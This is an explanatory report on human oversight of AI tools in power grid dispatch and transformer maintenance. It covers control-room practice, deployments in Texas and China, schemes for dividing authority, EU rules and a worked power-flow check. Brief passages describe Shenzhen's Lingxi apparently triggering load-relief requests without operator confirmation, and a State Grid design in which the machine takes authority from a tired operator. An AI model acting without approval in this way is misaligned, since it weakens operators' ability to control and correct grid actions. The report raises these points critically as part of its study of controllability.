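# Human-in-the-loop AI for power grid dispatch and equipment health: physical models, interpretability and control

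## What dispatchers and equipment engineers decide, and what AI now does for them

An electricity grid stores almost no energy, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Dispatch is the continuous work of setting generation, switching and other controls to keep the two matched within the grid's limits. Dispatchers do this from control rooms, in shifts around the clock. In the same grid company, equipment engineers look after the transformers, circuit breakers, cables and lines, most of which should last for decades. Both groups now use artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for forecasts but increasingly for suggestions about what to do next. In a human-in-the-loop design, a suggestion takes effect only after a person approves it. The two jobs differ greatly in what that decision involves and how much time there is to make it.

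### One shift in the control room

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas's load, handles roughly 1,250 generating units and serves more than 27 million customers, according to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). To monitor a system of that size, operators must rely on substation instruments, which send in voltages, line flows and switch positions every few seconds. Some readings arrive late, others are wrong, and they never agree exactly.

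State estimation turns these readings into a single consistent picture. The software searches for the set of voltages, written x, with a size and a phase angle at every connection point, that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σᵢ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

Here zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is the value circuit laws give for it if the voltages are x, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. Accurate instruments therefore count for more, and a reading far from its calculated value is probably faulty. A wrongly recorded switch position causes more trouble than a faulty reading because it changes the functions hᵢ, so the software fits good readings to the wrong network.

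The software can use the estimated state to calculate a power flow, which is the set of line flows and voltages that result from a given pattern of generation, demand and connections. Operators depend on this calculation because they cannot choose which lines electricity takes. Electricity spreads over every available path, mostly along those with the least impedance, so a change at one power station can load a line in a neighbouring region.

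Contingency analysis repeats the power flow calculation with one element removed at a time, such as a line, transformer or generator. The grid has N-1 security if it stays within its emergency limits after the loss of any single element. Suppose two parallel lines each carry 300 MW, well within their emergency limits of 500 MW. If one trips, nearly all of the 600 MW moves to the other and overloads it. The grid is therefore not N-1 secure, and the operator has to act before either line trips.

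The operator then picks a remedial action, a change in generation, switching or demand that corrects or prevents a breach of a limit. Redispatch raises output at one power station and lowers it at another, which usually costs money because the cheaper station produces less. Switching alters the network's connections. It costs almost nothing but changes the flow on every nearby line. Curtailment reduces the output of wind or solar farms. Load shedding disconnects customers, and operators use it only when the other options have run out.

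On 6 August 2026, Hangzhou's 24th hot day in a row, demand in one district was climbing fast and a 220 kV substation risked heavy loading. The shift leader in the city's control room typed the problem into an AI tool, which produced a map of the load and a plan for moving some of it to other supply routes (张, 张 and 张, 2026, *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*). Staff issue the dispatch orders themselves, based on such plans.

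In *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, Kroposki describes the operator's work as a chain of monitoring, alarms, a contingency, a similar past case, a study, a redispatch and control. Kroposki, who directs the power systems centre at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, takes the chain from the psychologist Gary Klein. In Klein's model, experienced people recognise a situation as one they have met before and test the action that worked then, instead of comparing every option. This approach is weakest when no past case is similar enough. In February 2021, demand in Texas reached 69 GW, above the 67 GW forecast for an extreme winter peak. Alarms can also arrive at a rate of 1,000 an hour, and Kroposki sees the greatest need for assistance in emergencies.

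### One transformer over the years

A large transformer consists of copper windings wrapped in paper and immersed in oil. The oil insulates and carries heat away. The paper slowly becomes brittle, faster when it is hot, and renewing it requires rebuilding the unit. Engineers care most about the hot-spot temperature, the highest temperature in the winding, because it governs how fast the paper ages.

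Equipment engineers cannot look at a transformer's winding while it is in service, so they work from indirect evidence. Sensors record load, oil temperature and sometimes gas content, and every few months or years someone sends an oil sample to a laboratory. Faults inside the tank break the oil down into gases, and the mixture depends on the fault. Arcing produces acetylene, for example, while severe overheating produces a lot of ethylene. Diagnosing faults from these gases is called dissolved gas analysis. Engineers combine the result with electrical tests, age and maintenance history to estimate the transformer's condition, and many companies reduce that estimate to a single score, the health index.

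The engineer then has four main choices: keep running the transformer as before, derate it (lower its permitted load so that the winding stays cooler), take it out of service and inspect it, or replace it. A new large transformer may take years to arrive.

An operator facing a possible overload may have only minutes to act. An engineer with a worrying oil sample can usually wait and take a second one, although a sudden rise in acetylene leaves much less time. Most of the operator's remedial actions are easy to undo, since a switch can be closed again and a generator can return to its old output. Load shedding is the exception, because customers cannot recover the hours they spent without power. The engineer can reverse a derating, but cannot undo scrapping a sound transformer or leaving a bad one in service until it catches fire.

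Errors also become apparent at different speeds. Dispatchers see the effects of a poor dispatch decision on their screens almost at once, and in the worst case outages spread from line to line and cause a blackout. A poor maintenance decision can go unnoticed for months. This difference affects how AI predictions can be checked. An AI load forecast can be compared with the actual load within hours, but a prediction that a transformer will fail is rarely tested cleanly, because engineers who believe it intervene.

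Decisions about equipment health affect dispatch. Derating a transformer gives the operator a tighter limit, and an inspection takes part of the grid out of service for days.

### What each kind of model produces

Forecasting models predict values for specific future times. One of ERCOT's tools predicts how much charge will remain in the batteries on its grid, in five-minute steps for the next two hours and in hourly steps for the next day and week. It averages forecasts from seven models and uses a separate neural network for some extreme weather.

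A learned power-flow approximation estimates line flows and voltages. Engineers train it on many cases that conventional software has already solved, and it can then estimate the results for a new case much faster than the full calculation. ERCOT, for example, limits the scope of its real-time studies because its optimisation with security limits takes so long to compute, and it says machine learning might help with this. But the output only approximates a solution of the equations, and the approximation may be inaccurate for a grid unlike those in the training set.

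A reinforcement learning model outputs an action, such as opening a switch or raising a generator's output. It has learned by trial and error in a simulator, where each action earned a reward or a penalty. The actions it learns to select depend on the rewards engineers choose. Since 2019, France's transmission company, RTE, has run competitions in which such models keep a simulated grid running.

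Fault classifiers produce a label, usually with a probability, such as "overheating, 80%". Some are simple enough to read, such as ERCOT's example of a decision tree that uses if-then questions about a transformer's history to predict whether it needs maintenance. Others are neural networks with no such visible steps.

Language models produce text and, if engineers connect them to other software, instructions for that software to run. Kroposki shows a research prototype of an alarm assistant that responds to a burst of alarms by proposing to re-run the power flow and then to redispatch, with a yes-or-no choice for the operator at each step. It matters a great deal whether a line flow comes from a power-flow program, which calculates it, or from the language model alone, which only writes a likely continuation of the text. Liu Youbo, a professor of electrical engineering at Sichuan University,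 says similarly in *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火*, an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua (卢, 2026), that a plan that sounds right may be one the grid cannot carry out, so it must pass calculation, simulation and human review.

### How far AI has reached real grid companies

In November 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, published a white paper on AI in real-time operations. The American Public Power Association's summary at the time emphasised the large volume of research and new products. Two years later, some of those products are in daily use, though adoption is uneven.

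Forecasting is the most established use. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that most AI tools in the energy sector have been for forecasting, and that Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses AI to run power-flow simulations. ERCOT already uses its battery forecasts and a similar tool for large flexible loads. 卢 reports that China Southern Power Grid, one of China's two main grid companies, has its own load-forecasting system. In August 2025, ERCOT still listed all uses closer to a dispatch decision only as possibilities.

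Chinese control rooms have gone further. China Southern's Shenzhen company has used a dispatch model called Lingxi since September 2025. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) reports that the distribution control room receives 20,000 to 30,000 alarm signals a day. Lingxi filters them first, which has cut the number an operator has to monitor from an average of 750 a day to fewer than 50. The model also checks a switching order in under twenty seconds, which used to take a person about half an hour. The newspaper gives no figure for important alarms that the filter removed by mistake, which is the number operators would most want because they can't act on alarms they don't receive.

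Besides giving advice, Lingxi starts a request for relief from companies that pool car chargers, air conditioning and batteries when its load forecast points to an overload. The newspaper does not mention an operator confirming the request. How much a company should let a tool do unasked is a separate question that involves legal duties.

The Hangzhou tool, Guangqing, belongs to State Grid, China's other main grid company, and is closer to an advisory tool. Its users say it saves half an hour or more per plan. The dispatch centre's deputy director also credits it with tripling dispatch efficiency and raising supply capability by 18.2%, but 张 and colleagues do not explain how the company measured either, so the figures are hard to use.

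State Grid has been running a more ambitious trial since February 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. *雄安有个“电力智能管家”* (李, 2026) describes an agent that predicts the state of the grid 48 hours ahead and, after a fault, draws up several plans for transferring load. It scores each plan on the number of switches to operate, line loading, risk to the grid and compatibility with protection settings. Every instruction must pass a safety check and be confirmed by a person, and the system logs the whole process. By late July the agent had handled more than 20 abnormal events. An operator there says that a severe fault used to take hours to handle, whereas the agent delivers a plan in a minute. This comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because the plan still has to be carried out before supply is restored.

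Counts of AI projects are less informative than these cases. The Chinese state broadcaster CRI (2025) reported that State Grid had its Guangming model at headquarters and in 27 provincial companies, with more than 600 application scenarios. But those scenarios include customer service and business management as well as grid operation.

North American grid operators have mostly applied AI first to the paperwork around dispatch. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses a tool from Google's Tapestry project to review applications for new connections. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, rules out autonomous operation and writes that "the discretion of the operator is more important than ever". The California Independent System Operator is piloting a language-model assistant that looks for anomalies in maintenance requests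 and recommends next steps. Operators keep the final decision, according to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*. In Europe, operators at the Dutch-German company TenneT have tested GridOptions, a tool that proposes switching actions.

Much other work is still at the research stage. Kroposki's laboratory is developing eGridGPT, which combines a language model with a simulated copy of the grid. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues' *A large language model for advanced power dispatch* presents a model for adjusting and monitoring operation and for black start, the restoration of a grid after a total collapse. A group at South China University of Technology proposes to introduce such agents in stages, beginning with separate helpers for tasks such as forecasting and fault analysis. 朱 (2026) reports in *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* that the group regards power-flow limits,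 N-1 checks and human takeover as indispensable. One project has reached the demonstration stage. Seetao, a trade news site, reports that a model from China Southern and the Huairou National Laboratory infers the state of the grid within 35 milliseconds and has run in Dali, Yunnan province.

Maintenance departments use AI mainly to sort and rank. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) lists setting maintenance priorities among current uses at US utilities, and *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions facility inspections. Khan writes that AI tools can assess transformer health, though no PJM system does so yet. In December 2026 China's National Energy Administration put a State Grid project in Zhejiang on a list of 93 AI pilots. The project aims to monitor high-voltage direct-current equipment, support decisions on defects and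 coordinate inspection robots, according to *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (徐 and 张, 2026). *Technical Challenges and Development Pathway of Intelligent Maintenance in Power Equipment* (Li, Lin and Bian, 2026) shows that a harder task, reasoning about a complicated fault in a way that an engineer can trust, remains a research problem.

A utility's control over its AI depends partly on how it acquires it. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Idaho National Laboratory, distinguishes between building a tool, buying a product that already contains one, and installing devices, such as smart meters, with a model inside. Large utilities can test several tools on their own testbeds. Small ones generally buy, and they often lack the bargaining power to get suppliers to make changes.

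Several things hold back wider use of AI. ERCOT describes much of its own data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. An expert quoted by Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, says that AI in Chinese dispatch mostly assists decisions, partly because the law does not settle who is responsible for a tool's errors. One of Wilden's interviewees doubts that most utilities could reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. The most difficult obstacle is extreme weather. Chen Deliang, a climate scientist at Tsinghua University, tells 卢 that there are few historical examples of long heatwaves, droughts and spells with little wind or sun for AI to learn from. These conditions are the most dangerous for the energy system and the ones in which AI is most likely to be wrong.

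## Deciding what the AI may do and how a person can stop it

In Xiong'an, State Grid's agent acts on the grid only after a person confirms its plan, while in Shenzhen, Lingxi apparently sends requests for relief to car-charging and battery companies without waiting for approval. Before installing a tool, a grid company has to decide whether the tool needs a person's approval to act, because the software's access rights, shift staffing and operator training all depend on that decision.

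The aim is controllability, meaning that authorised people can limit, refuse, override and switch off an AI tool while the grid or equipment stays safe. Maintaining safety is the hardest part. Switching the tool off is easy, but the company must also know what will take over its work a second later.

### Three schemes for dividing authority

NERC, a European research project called AI4REALNET and a group of State Grid researchers have each sorted grid AI into three levels, and the levels roughly correspond.

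| Scheme | The person acts | Person and tool share the work | The tool acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC | Decision support | Co-pilot | Active control |
| AI4REALNET | Full human control | Co-learning | Full AI-based control |
| State Grid researchers | Human-dominated | Cooperative | Machine-dominated |

NERC's levels, from its November 2024 white paper, depend on how close the software comes to operating equipment. AI4REALNET covers railways and air traffic as well as electricity. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, describes the project's goal as a balance between human control and automation. The State Grid scheme comes from *Framework and Key Technologies of Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence System* (2024) by Fan, Guo and colleagues, most of whom work at State Grid's research institute.

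The schemes differ most in the middle column. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) defines AI4REALNET's shared mode as one in which the person and the AI can each observe, decide and act independently. Each must therefore always know what the other is doing. A co-pilot that only prepares a command for the operator's signature gives the operator much more control than this shared mode does, so the word "co-pilot" in a supplier's brochure is a poor guide to how much control the operator keeps.

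Even under full AI-based control, the operator combines simple automatic functions, each easy to understand, and ideally never has to intervene in any of them. If something fails, the system must drop to a lower level of automation, where the operator can control the details by hand.

The State Grid researchers go furthest in letting authority pass between the operator and the machine during a shift. In one of their designs, the operator takes over in emergencies and rare events, and the machine requests a takeover when it has an internal error or meets a task beyond its functions. The machine may also take authority from the operator when it can manage alone or when the operator is tired. In another design, software predicts what the operator is about to do and corrects it. Both arrangements are controllable only if the operator can take authority back immediately. Fan and colleagues acknowledge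 that humans still dominate dispatch in practice.

All these labels describe whole tools, but authority should be set for each action, because the same software might safely update a forecast without approval and still need permission to open a switch. Leyli-abadi and colleagues accept that no single division of tasks suits every situation. They place TenneT's GridOptions under full human control and would consider more advanced modes only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable.

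### The State Grid design: two loops and a separate zone

Fan and colleagues divide grid control into a fast inner loop and a slower outer loop. In the inner loop, automatic protection and control systems read live measurements and act on the grid directly, with little human involvement. In the outer loop, operators and software jointly make decisions about matters such as schedules and responses to faults, and this is where the researchers mainly want to use AI.

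The computers also sit in separate security zones. The dispatch system runs in a production control area. The AI platform runs in a management area between the production area and the internet, along with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid on which operators and the AI can experiment. Data crosses between the two areas only through physical isolation devices, one for each direction. Engineers can therefore train models with open-source software and outside data without exposing the dispatch system to either.

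Engineers send a copy of the trained model through the inward device to the production area, where it can work on live data. An isolation device can block an intruder's connection, but it can't detect that a model is giving bad advice. Operators also need an off-switch in the production area, because cutting the link between the zones stops updates but leaves the copy running.

For sharing out the work, Fan and colleagues propose an optimisation. For each task i, Aᵢ is 1 if the machine does it alone and 0 if person and machine do it together. The software chooses the values of Aᵢ that make this sum as small as possible:

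f = Σⱼ αⱼ Σᵢ [gⱼ(Mᵢ)Aᵢ + g″ⱼ(Hᵢ, Mᵢ)(1 − Aᵢ)]

Mᵢ and Hᵢ are the machine's and the operator's ability at the task. The functions gⱼ and g″ⱼ give the penalty for each arrangement on measure j, such as risk or the operator's effort, and the weights αⱼ add up to 1. The formula has no terms linking tasks, so each task goes to the arrangement with the lower overall penalty.

Suppose that for one switching task the machine alone scores 0 for effort and 0.6 for risk, while joint work scores 1 and 0.2. With equal weights, the machine gets the task because its total is lower, at 0.3 against 0.6 for joint work. If risk has a weight of 0.8, the machine's total rises to 0.48 and the total for joint work falls to 0.36, so the operator stays involved. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides how much authority the machine has, and should be identifiable. The formula also does not include the option of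 a person working alone.

When a model's results fall below a set standard, engineers retrain it if the task can wait. If it can't, a person makes the decision instead. This is sensible, but it gives people the worst cases and the least time to handle them, just when Kroposki thinks they most need a machine's help. Any design that relies on a person taking over has to prepare the operator well in advance, for example by having the tool raise an alarm when its confidence in an action is low.

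### What people approve when there is no time to ask them

Some actions have to happen before anyone could read an alarm. When a short circuit occurs on a high-voltage line, protection relays detect it and open the line's breakers, typically within about a tenth of a second. If they take much longer, nearby generators can fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

A sudden loss of generation leaves slightly more time. The grid's frequency, normally 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and China, starts to fall at a rate of

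df/dt = −f₀ΔP / (2HS)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the capacity of the generators still running and H their inertia, measured as the number of seconds for which their spinning parts could supply full output. If 10% of the power disappears and H is 4 seconds, frequency falls at first by 0.625 Hz a second. Unless other generators respond, it reaches 49 Hz, where automatic load shedding begins in continental Europe, in 1.6 seconds. A model as fast as the one demonstrated in Dali could keep up with this. A person could not.

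People approve a rule in advance. For load shedding, the rule sets the frequency that triggers each stage, the delay before it acts, the amount of demand to disconnect and the feeders (local supply lines) to switch off. It also lists the customers to spare, such as hospitals. Engineers simulate the rule, a named manager signs it and field staff test the relays. The approval should expire on a set date, or sooner if the grid changes enough to invalidate the simulations.

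AI can help write such rules. It might suggest a new choice of feeders as demand moves around a city, or recalculate every few minutes which generators to trip if a particular line fails. The operator approves the resulting table in advance, and simple relay logic selects the right row when a fault occurs. Letting a learned model choose the action at the moment of the fault is a much bigger step, because nobody can list everything the model might do, so engineers can't review it all beforehand as they can a table.

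Risk alone is not enough to decide how much authority the AI should have. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes letting AI decide low-risk matters, having people supervise its proposals at moderate risk, and limiting it to a supporting role at high risk, where a person makes the final decision. Emergency load shedding is plainly high-risk, but its fastest form happens too quickly for a person to make the final decision. The assessment therefore has to consider the available time first, and then the risk.

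### A procedure for assigning authority

A grid company can work through these steps for each action:

1. **Time.** Add up how long a person needs to notice the problem, check the proposal, decide and carry out the action. If the grid allows less than that, approve a fixed rule in advance and keep learned models out of the live decision.
2. **Reversibility.** Establish whether staff can restore the earlier state, and whether doing so would repair the harm.
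3. **Consequence.** Estimate the worst credible result of a wrong action, and also of wrongly doing nothing.
4. **Authority.** Let the tool act alone only if staff can reverse the action and the worst result is small. Otherwise require a person's approval, and a second person's if the harm could be large or permanent and time allows.
5. **Ways out.** Specify refusal, override, off-switch and fallback, and rehearse them with the people who will use them.

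The arithmetic in the first step shows whether the operator will have time to check the tool's proposal. Suppose a line can carry an overload for 20 minutes. The operator needs one minute to notice it, three to check a plan by running a power flow, two to decide and five to switch. That takes 11 minutes and leaves nine for another attempt if the first plan looks wrong. If the tool takes ten minutes to produce its proposal, the total is 21, and the operator must either skip the check or miss the deadline.

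A tool's output should also have the same authority level as the action it triggers. A load forecast shown on a screen is only information, but Lingxi's forecast starts a request that may change how hundreds of chargers and air conditioners operate, so the company should assess it as a remedial action.

The arrangement below results from applying the procedure to four common actions. Refusal means the person declines a proposal, and override means the person substitutes a different value or action. An off-switch stops the tool entirely, and the fallback then takes over the tool's work.

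| Action | Who decides | Refusal | Override | Off-switch | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast update | Tool, within a set band; operator confirms larger jumps | Previous forecast stays in use | Operator enters a value with an expiry time | Stops new forecasts | Simpler forecast already running in parallel |
| Switching proposal | Operator, every time | No answer counts as no | Operator edits the plan or reverses a step | Cuts the tool's link to the control system | Power-flow study and prepared switching or redispatch plans |
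| Emergency load shedding | Relays, under a signed rule; operator for slower manual shedding | Protection engineer rejects new settings before use | Operator sheds more load or restores supply | Stops new suggestions; relays keep their approved settings | Fixed relay settings and a manual shedding list |
| Taking a transformer out of service | Equipment engineer on condition; operator on timing | Unit stays in service, with a reason and a date for the next test | Engineer derates the unit or brings the outage forward | Stops new recommendations | Scheduled oil tests, temperature alarms and protection relays |

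**Forecast update.** A new forecast replaces the old one every few minutes or hours, so asking an operator to approve each one would waste their attention. The danger is a sudden jump or a steady bias that leaves too little generation in reserve. Switching the tool off does not undo schedules that other software has already built from its forecasts. To take over, the operator needs to know which schedules those are, how old the last good forecast is, and how far off the tool has recently been in similar weather.

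**Switching proposal.** GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead, which gives a person ample time to decide. Proposals for a live fault leave less time and should expire as soon as the grid changes enough to make them wrong. Operators can usually reverse a switching action, but once a line is open, the voltages at its two ends can drift so far apart in phase that the breaker's safety check prevents it from being closed again. A plan with several steps therefore needs a safe stopping point after each one. An operator who takes over halfway must know which steps are complete, which single failures the grid could no longer withstand, and how to restore the original configuration.

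**Emergency load shedding.** An off-switch for the AI would be dangerous if it also disabled the relays. The AI should not be able to change relay settings, so that switching it off leaves the last approved rule in force. The relays should measure frequency themselves and keep working if communications fail. Only authorised protection staff should be able to disarm them, under a separate procedure. After an automatic shed, the operator must know which stages have acted, how much load remains to shed and whether frequency is steady enough to reconnect customers. Reconnecting too early could set off the relays again.

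There are usually days to decide whether to take a transformer out of service, so an engineer and an operator can share the decision. The engineer judges the transformer's condition, and the operator judges when the grid can spare it, since the outage itself may leave the grid without N-1 security. Refusing the outage leaves a possibly faulty transformer energised, so a refusal needs a reason and a date. The operator has to know what load the neighbouring transformers would pick up and how long it would take to bring the unit back. If there is a violent internal fault, conventional relays disconnect the transformer automatically.

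### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed requirements. Under Annex III, an AI system is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. The duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties apply to systems already in service by then only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. State-owned grid companies will need to find out whether they count as public authorities, and all providers and users will need to know whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change.

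The July amendments did not change Article 14, on human oversight. It requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence against it), interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. Article 26 adds that the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together these provisions come close to the definition of controllability.

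Whether they apply to a particular grid tool depends on whether it counts as a "safety component". Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools used solely for convenience, automation or performance unrelated to safety do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the high-risk category for infrastructure as narrow because a system must meet several conditions at once.

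The European Commission's draft examples in *Critical Infrastructure* show how narrow the high-risk category may be. It includes a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. It excludes demand forecasts and tools that warn the control room of a coming outage. It also excludes predictive maintenance for gas pipelines where separate safety systems keep working, which suggests that most transformer-health tools will be excluded too. A switching tool like GridOptions seems closer to the high-risk example, although no example covers it directly.

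Some of this reasoning is weak. The European Commission correctly argues that a false outage warning causes no outage, but a missed warning might cause one if operators have come to depend on the tool. The Commission also concedes that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect stability, yet it excludes such forecasting for lack of a direct link to harm. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers components whose failure endangers people. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) date from May, before the definition changed, and are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

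Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whatever the risk class, though the European Parliament and Council added in July that they need not guarantee any individual's level. If a grid company turns a purchased forecaster into a high-risk switching tool, it will legally become the provider. The original supplier will then have to disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. Small utilities with little bargaining power would benefit from checking the contract for that exclusion before they sign.

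In North America, NERC's position is that the operator has the final input. It states this in a white paper, which is advisory, unlike its enforceable reliability standards. In December 2025, US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published non-binding guidance on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* advises operators of such equipment to understand the AI they use, consider whether they need it, set up governance for it, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

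Chinese policy has mainly promoted adoption. The 2017 national AI plan, cited by Fan and colleagues, made human-machine collaboration a key research direction. In September 2025, China's planning commission and energy administration set a target of having at least five specialised large models in deep use across the energy industries, including grids, by 2027. Liability for a tool's errors remains unsettled, according to the expert quoted by Dialogue Earth.

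### Whether a final approval is enough

PJM, the California system operator and State Grid's Xiong'an project all leave the final decision to a person. Human approval is useful because an operator may know about something that isn't in the model's data, such as a repair crew on a line or a call from the neighbouring control room. It also gives someone a chance to catch a software error before it reaches a breaker, and it makes someone answerable for the order.

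Critics reply that operators may be held responsible for plans they had no means to check. Lingxi, for example, checks switching orders far faster than a person can. If managers plan the shift around its speed, the operator who signs won't have time to repeat the checks. The signature then adds very little protection, but investigators can still use it to assign blame. Habitual approval weakens that protection further, even when operators do have time to check.

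Liu and Xu offer a way to tell the two situations apart. They borrow the idea of meaningful human control from the debate on autonomous weapons, where it still has no agreed definition. In their version, a person must understand how the system reaches its decisions and be able to intervene with real effect, and responsibility must be traceable. They also stress that a person's correction has to change the outcome. An interface with an "approve" button and a disabled "reject" button would fail this requirement. So would one that lets the operator reject a plan but leaves only four minutes to find a workable alternative.

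EU law partly addresses the critics' concerns, because it puts duties on the provider and the company as well as the operator. But the Commission's draft examples partly undo this. They exclude the outage-warning tool in part because it only adds to the control room's options and leaves the operator to act. Leaving the decision to a person therefore helps exempt a tool from rules meant to make human decisions effective.

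The critics are right about any approval given without enough time, an independent check and a usable alternative. A company that cannot provide all three should narrow what the tool may propose, or replace live approval with a rule that people sign in advance. Such a rule also shifts responsibility. If relays disconnect a hospital because it was missing from the list of protected customers, the people who drew up and signed the list should answer for it, not the operator on shift.

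## Checking a proposed dispatch action with a power-flow model

An operator needs an independent check before approving a remedial action, and for most actions that check is a power flow. A solver can predict the effect of a redispatch or switching action whether a neural network, a language model or a colleague proposed it.

### The check, step by step

Control rooms already run state estimation, power flow and contingency analysis in that order, as Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*. To check an AI's proposal, the operator or the software applies it to the estimated state before running the other two:

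1. Take the latest state estimate, and note its age and how well it fits the measurements.
2. Apply the proposal to a copy of that state by changing generator outputs, switch positions or demand.
3. Solve the power flow. If the solver finds no solution, the proposal has not passed.
4. Compare every result with its normal limit, the level the equipment can withstand indefinitely.
5. Remove one element, solve again and compare the results with the emergency limits. Restore the element and repeat for every other contingency on the list.
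6. Pass the proposal, amend it or reject it. An amended proposal goes back to step 2.

Emergency limits are higher than normal ones because a line takes time to heat up. It can carry the extra power for a limited period, often 15 to 30 minutes, while the operator responds.

The operator should also see the results for taking no action, because a proposal that fails the check may still improve on the present state. If a plan has several switching steps, the check has to cover the grid after each one, since a plan that ends in a safe arrangement can pass through an unsafe one on the way.

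The power-flow solver should be conventional software, separate from the AI. If a tool used a learned power-flow approximation to find its proposal, checking the proposal with the same approximation would repeat any error. Operators can amend a proposal that fails the check by hand, and some dispatch models correct their own proposals before showing them.

### The linear equations and what they omit

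For a line with negligible resistance between nodes i and j, the flow of active power, the kind that does useful work, is

Pᵢⱼ = VᵢVⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

Here V is the size of the voltage at each node, θ is its phase angle and x is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. Similar equations govern reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. Reactive power does no useful work, but it largely determines voltage and takes up line capacity. A full (AC) power flow solves all these equations together, starting from a guess and improving it until the power entering and leaving every node balances.

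Engineers often use a linear version, called the DC power flow because it resembles the equations for a direct-current circuit. It sets every voltage to its nominal value, ignores resistance and replaces the sine of the angle difference with the difference itself:

Fᵢⱼ = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ

Gᵢ − Dᵢ = Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ

The first equation gives the flow on each line. The second makes a node's generation G minus its demand D equal to the total flow leaving it. The solver sets one angle to zero as a reference and finds the others in a single step.

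Replacing the sine of the angle difference with the angle itself introduces little error. The linear flow is about 0.5% too high at 10 degrees and almost 5% too high at 30 degrees. The other simplifications matter more. A DC power flow leaves out reactive power, voltage changes and losses, so it cannot detect a voltage outside its limits, and it understates the loading of any line that also carries reactive power.

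Software can quickly estimate the effects of thousands of outages with simple multiplication, then run the full AC calculation on the ones that look worst. But an outage that causes a serious voltage problem with only modest line flows can rank low in the first step and never get the full calculation.

### A worked example with three nodes

Three lines of equal reactance x join three nodes in a triangle. Generators at nodes 1 and 2 supply a 300 MW load at node 3. With θ₃ set to zero, the balances at the two generator nodes are

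G₁ = (2θ₁ − θ₂) / x

G₂ = (2θ₂ − θ₁) / x

Solving these for the angles and substituting them into the flow equation gives

F₁₃ = (2G₁ + G₂) / 3

F₂₃ = (G₁ + 2G₂) / 3

F₁₂ = (G₁ − G₂) / 3

Two thirds of the power from node 1 takes the direct line to the load. The other third goes through node 2, a route with twice the reactance.

G₁ is currently 240 MW and G₂ is 60 MW, so line 1-3 carries 180 MW, 5 MW over its normal limit. An AI tool proposes moving 30 MW of generation from node 1 to node 2. The table shows the full check for that proposal, for no action and for a larger move, with limit breaches in bold.

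| Flow in MW | Limit | No action | Move 30 MW | Move 40 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lines in service: line 1-3 | 175 | **180** | 170 | 167 |
| All lines in service: line 2-3 | 175 | 120 | 130 | 133 |
| All lines in service: line 1-2 | 150 | 60 | 40 | 33 |
| After losing 1-3: line 2-3 | 320 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| After losing 1-3: line 1-2 | 200 | **240** | **210** | 200 |
| After losing 2-3: line 1-3 | 320 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
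| After losing 2-3: line 1-2 | 200 | 60 | 90 | 100 |
| After losing 1-2: line 1-3 | 320 | 240 | 210 | 200 |
| After losing 1-2: line 2-3 | 320 | 60 | 90 | 100 |

The proposal reduces the flow on line 1-3 to 170 MW and meets every normal limit, as the operator wanted. However, it fails one contingency, the loss of line 1-3. The generator at node 1 can then reach the load only through node 2, so its full output of 210 MW flows onto line 1-2, above that line's emergency limit of 200 MW.

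The proposal should be amended rather than rejected outright, because the present state is worse, with the same outage putting 240 MW on line 1-2. The flow on that line after the outage equals G₁, so node 1 must produce no more than 200 MW, which requires moving at least 40 MW of generation away from it. Clearing the overload alone would take only 15 MW, so a tool that looked for the cheapest way to clear it would fall well short of the 40 MW needed for N-1 security.

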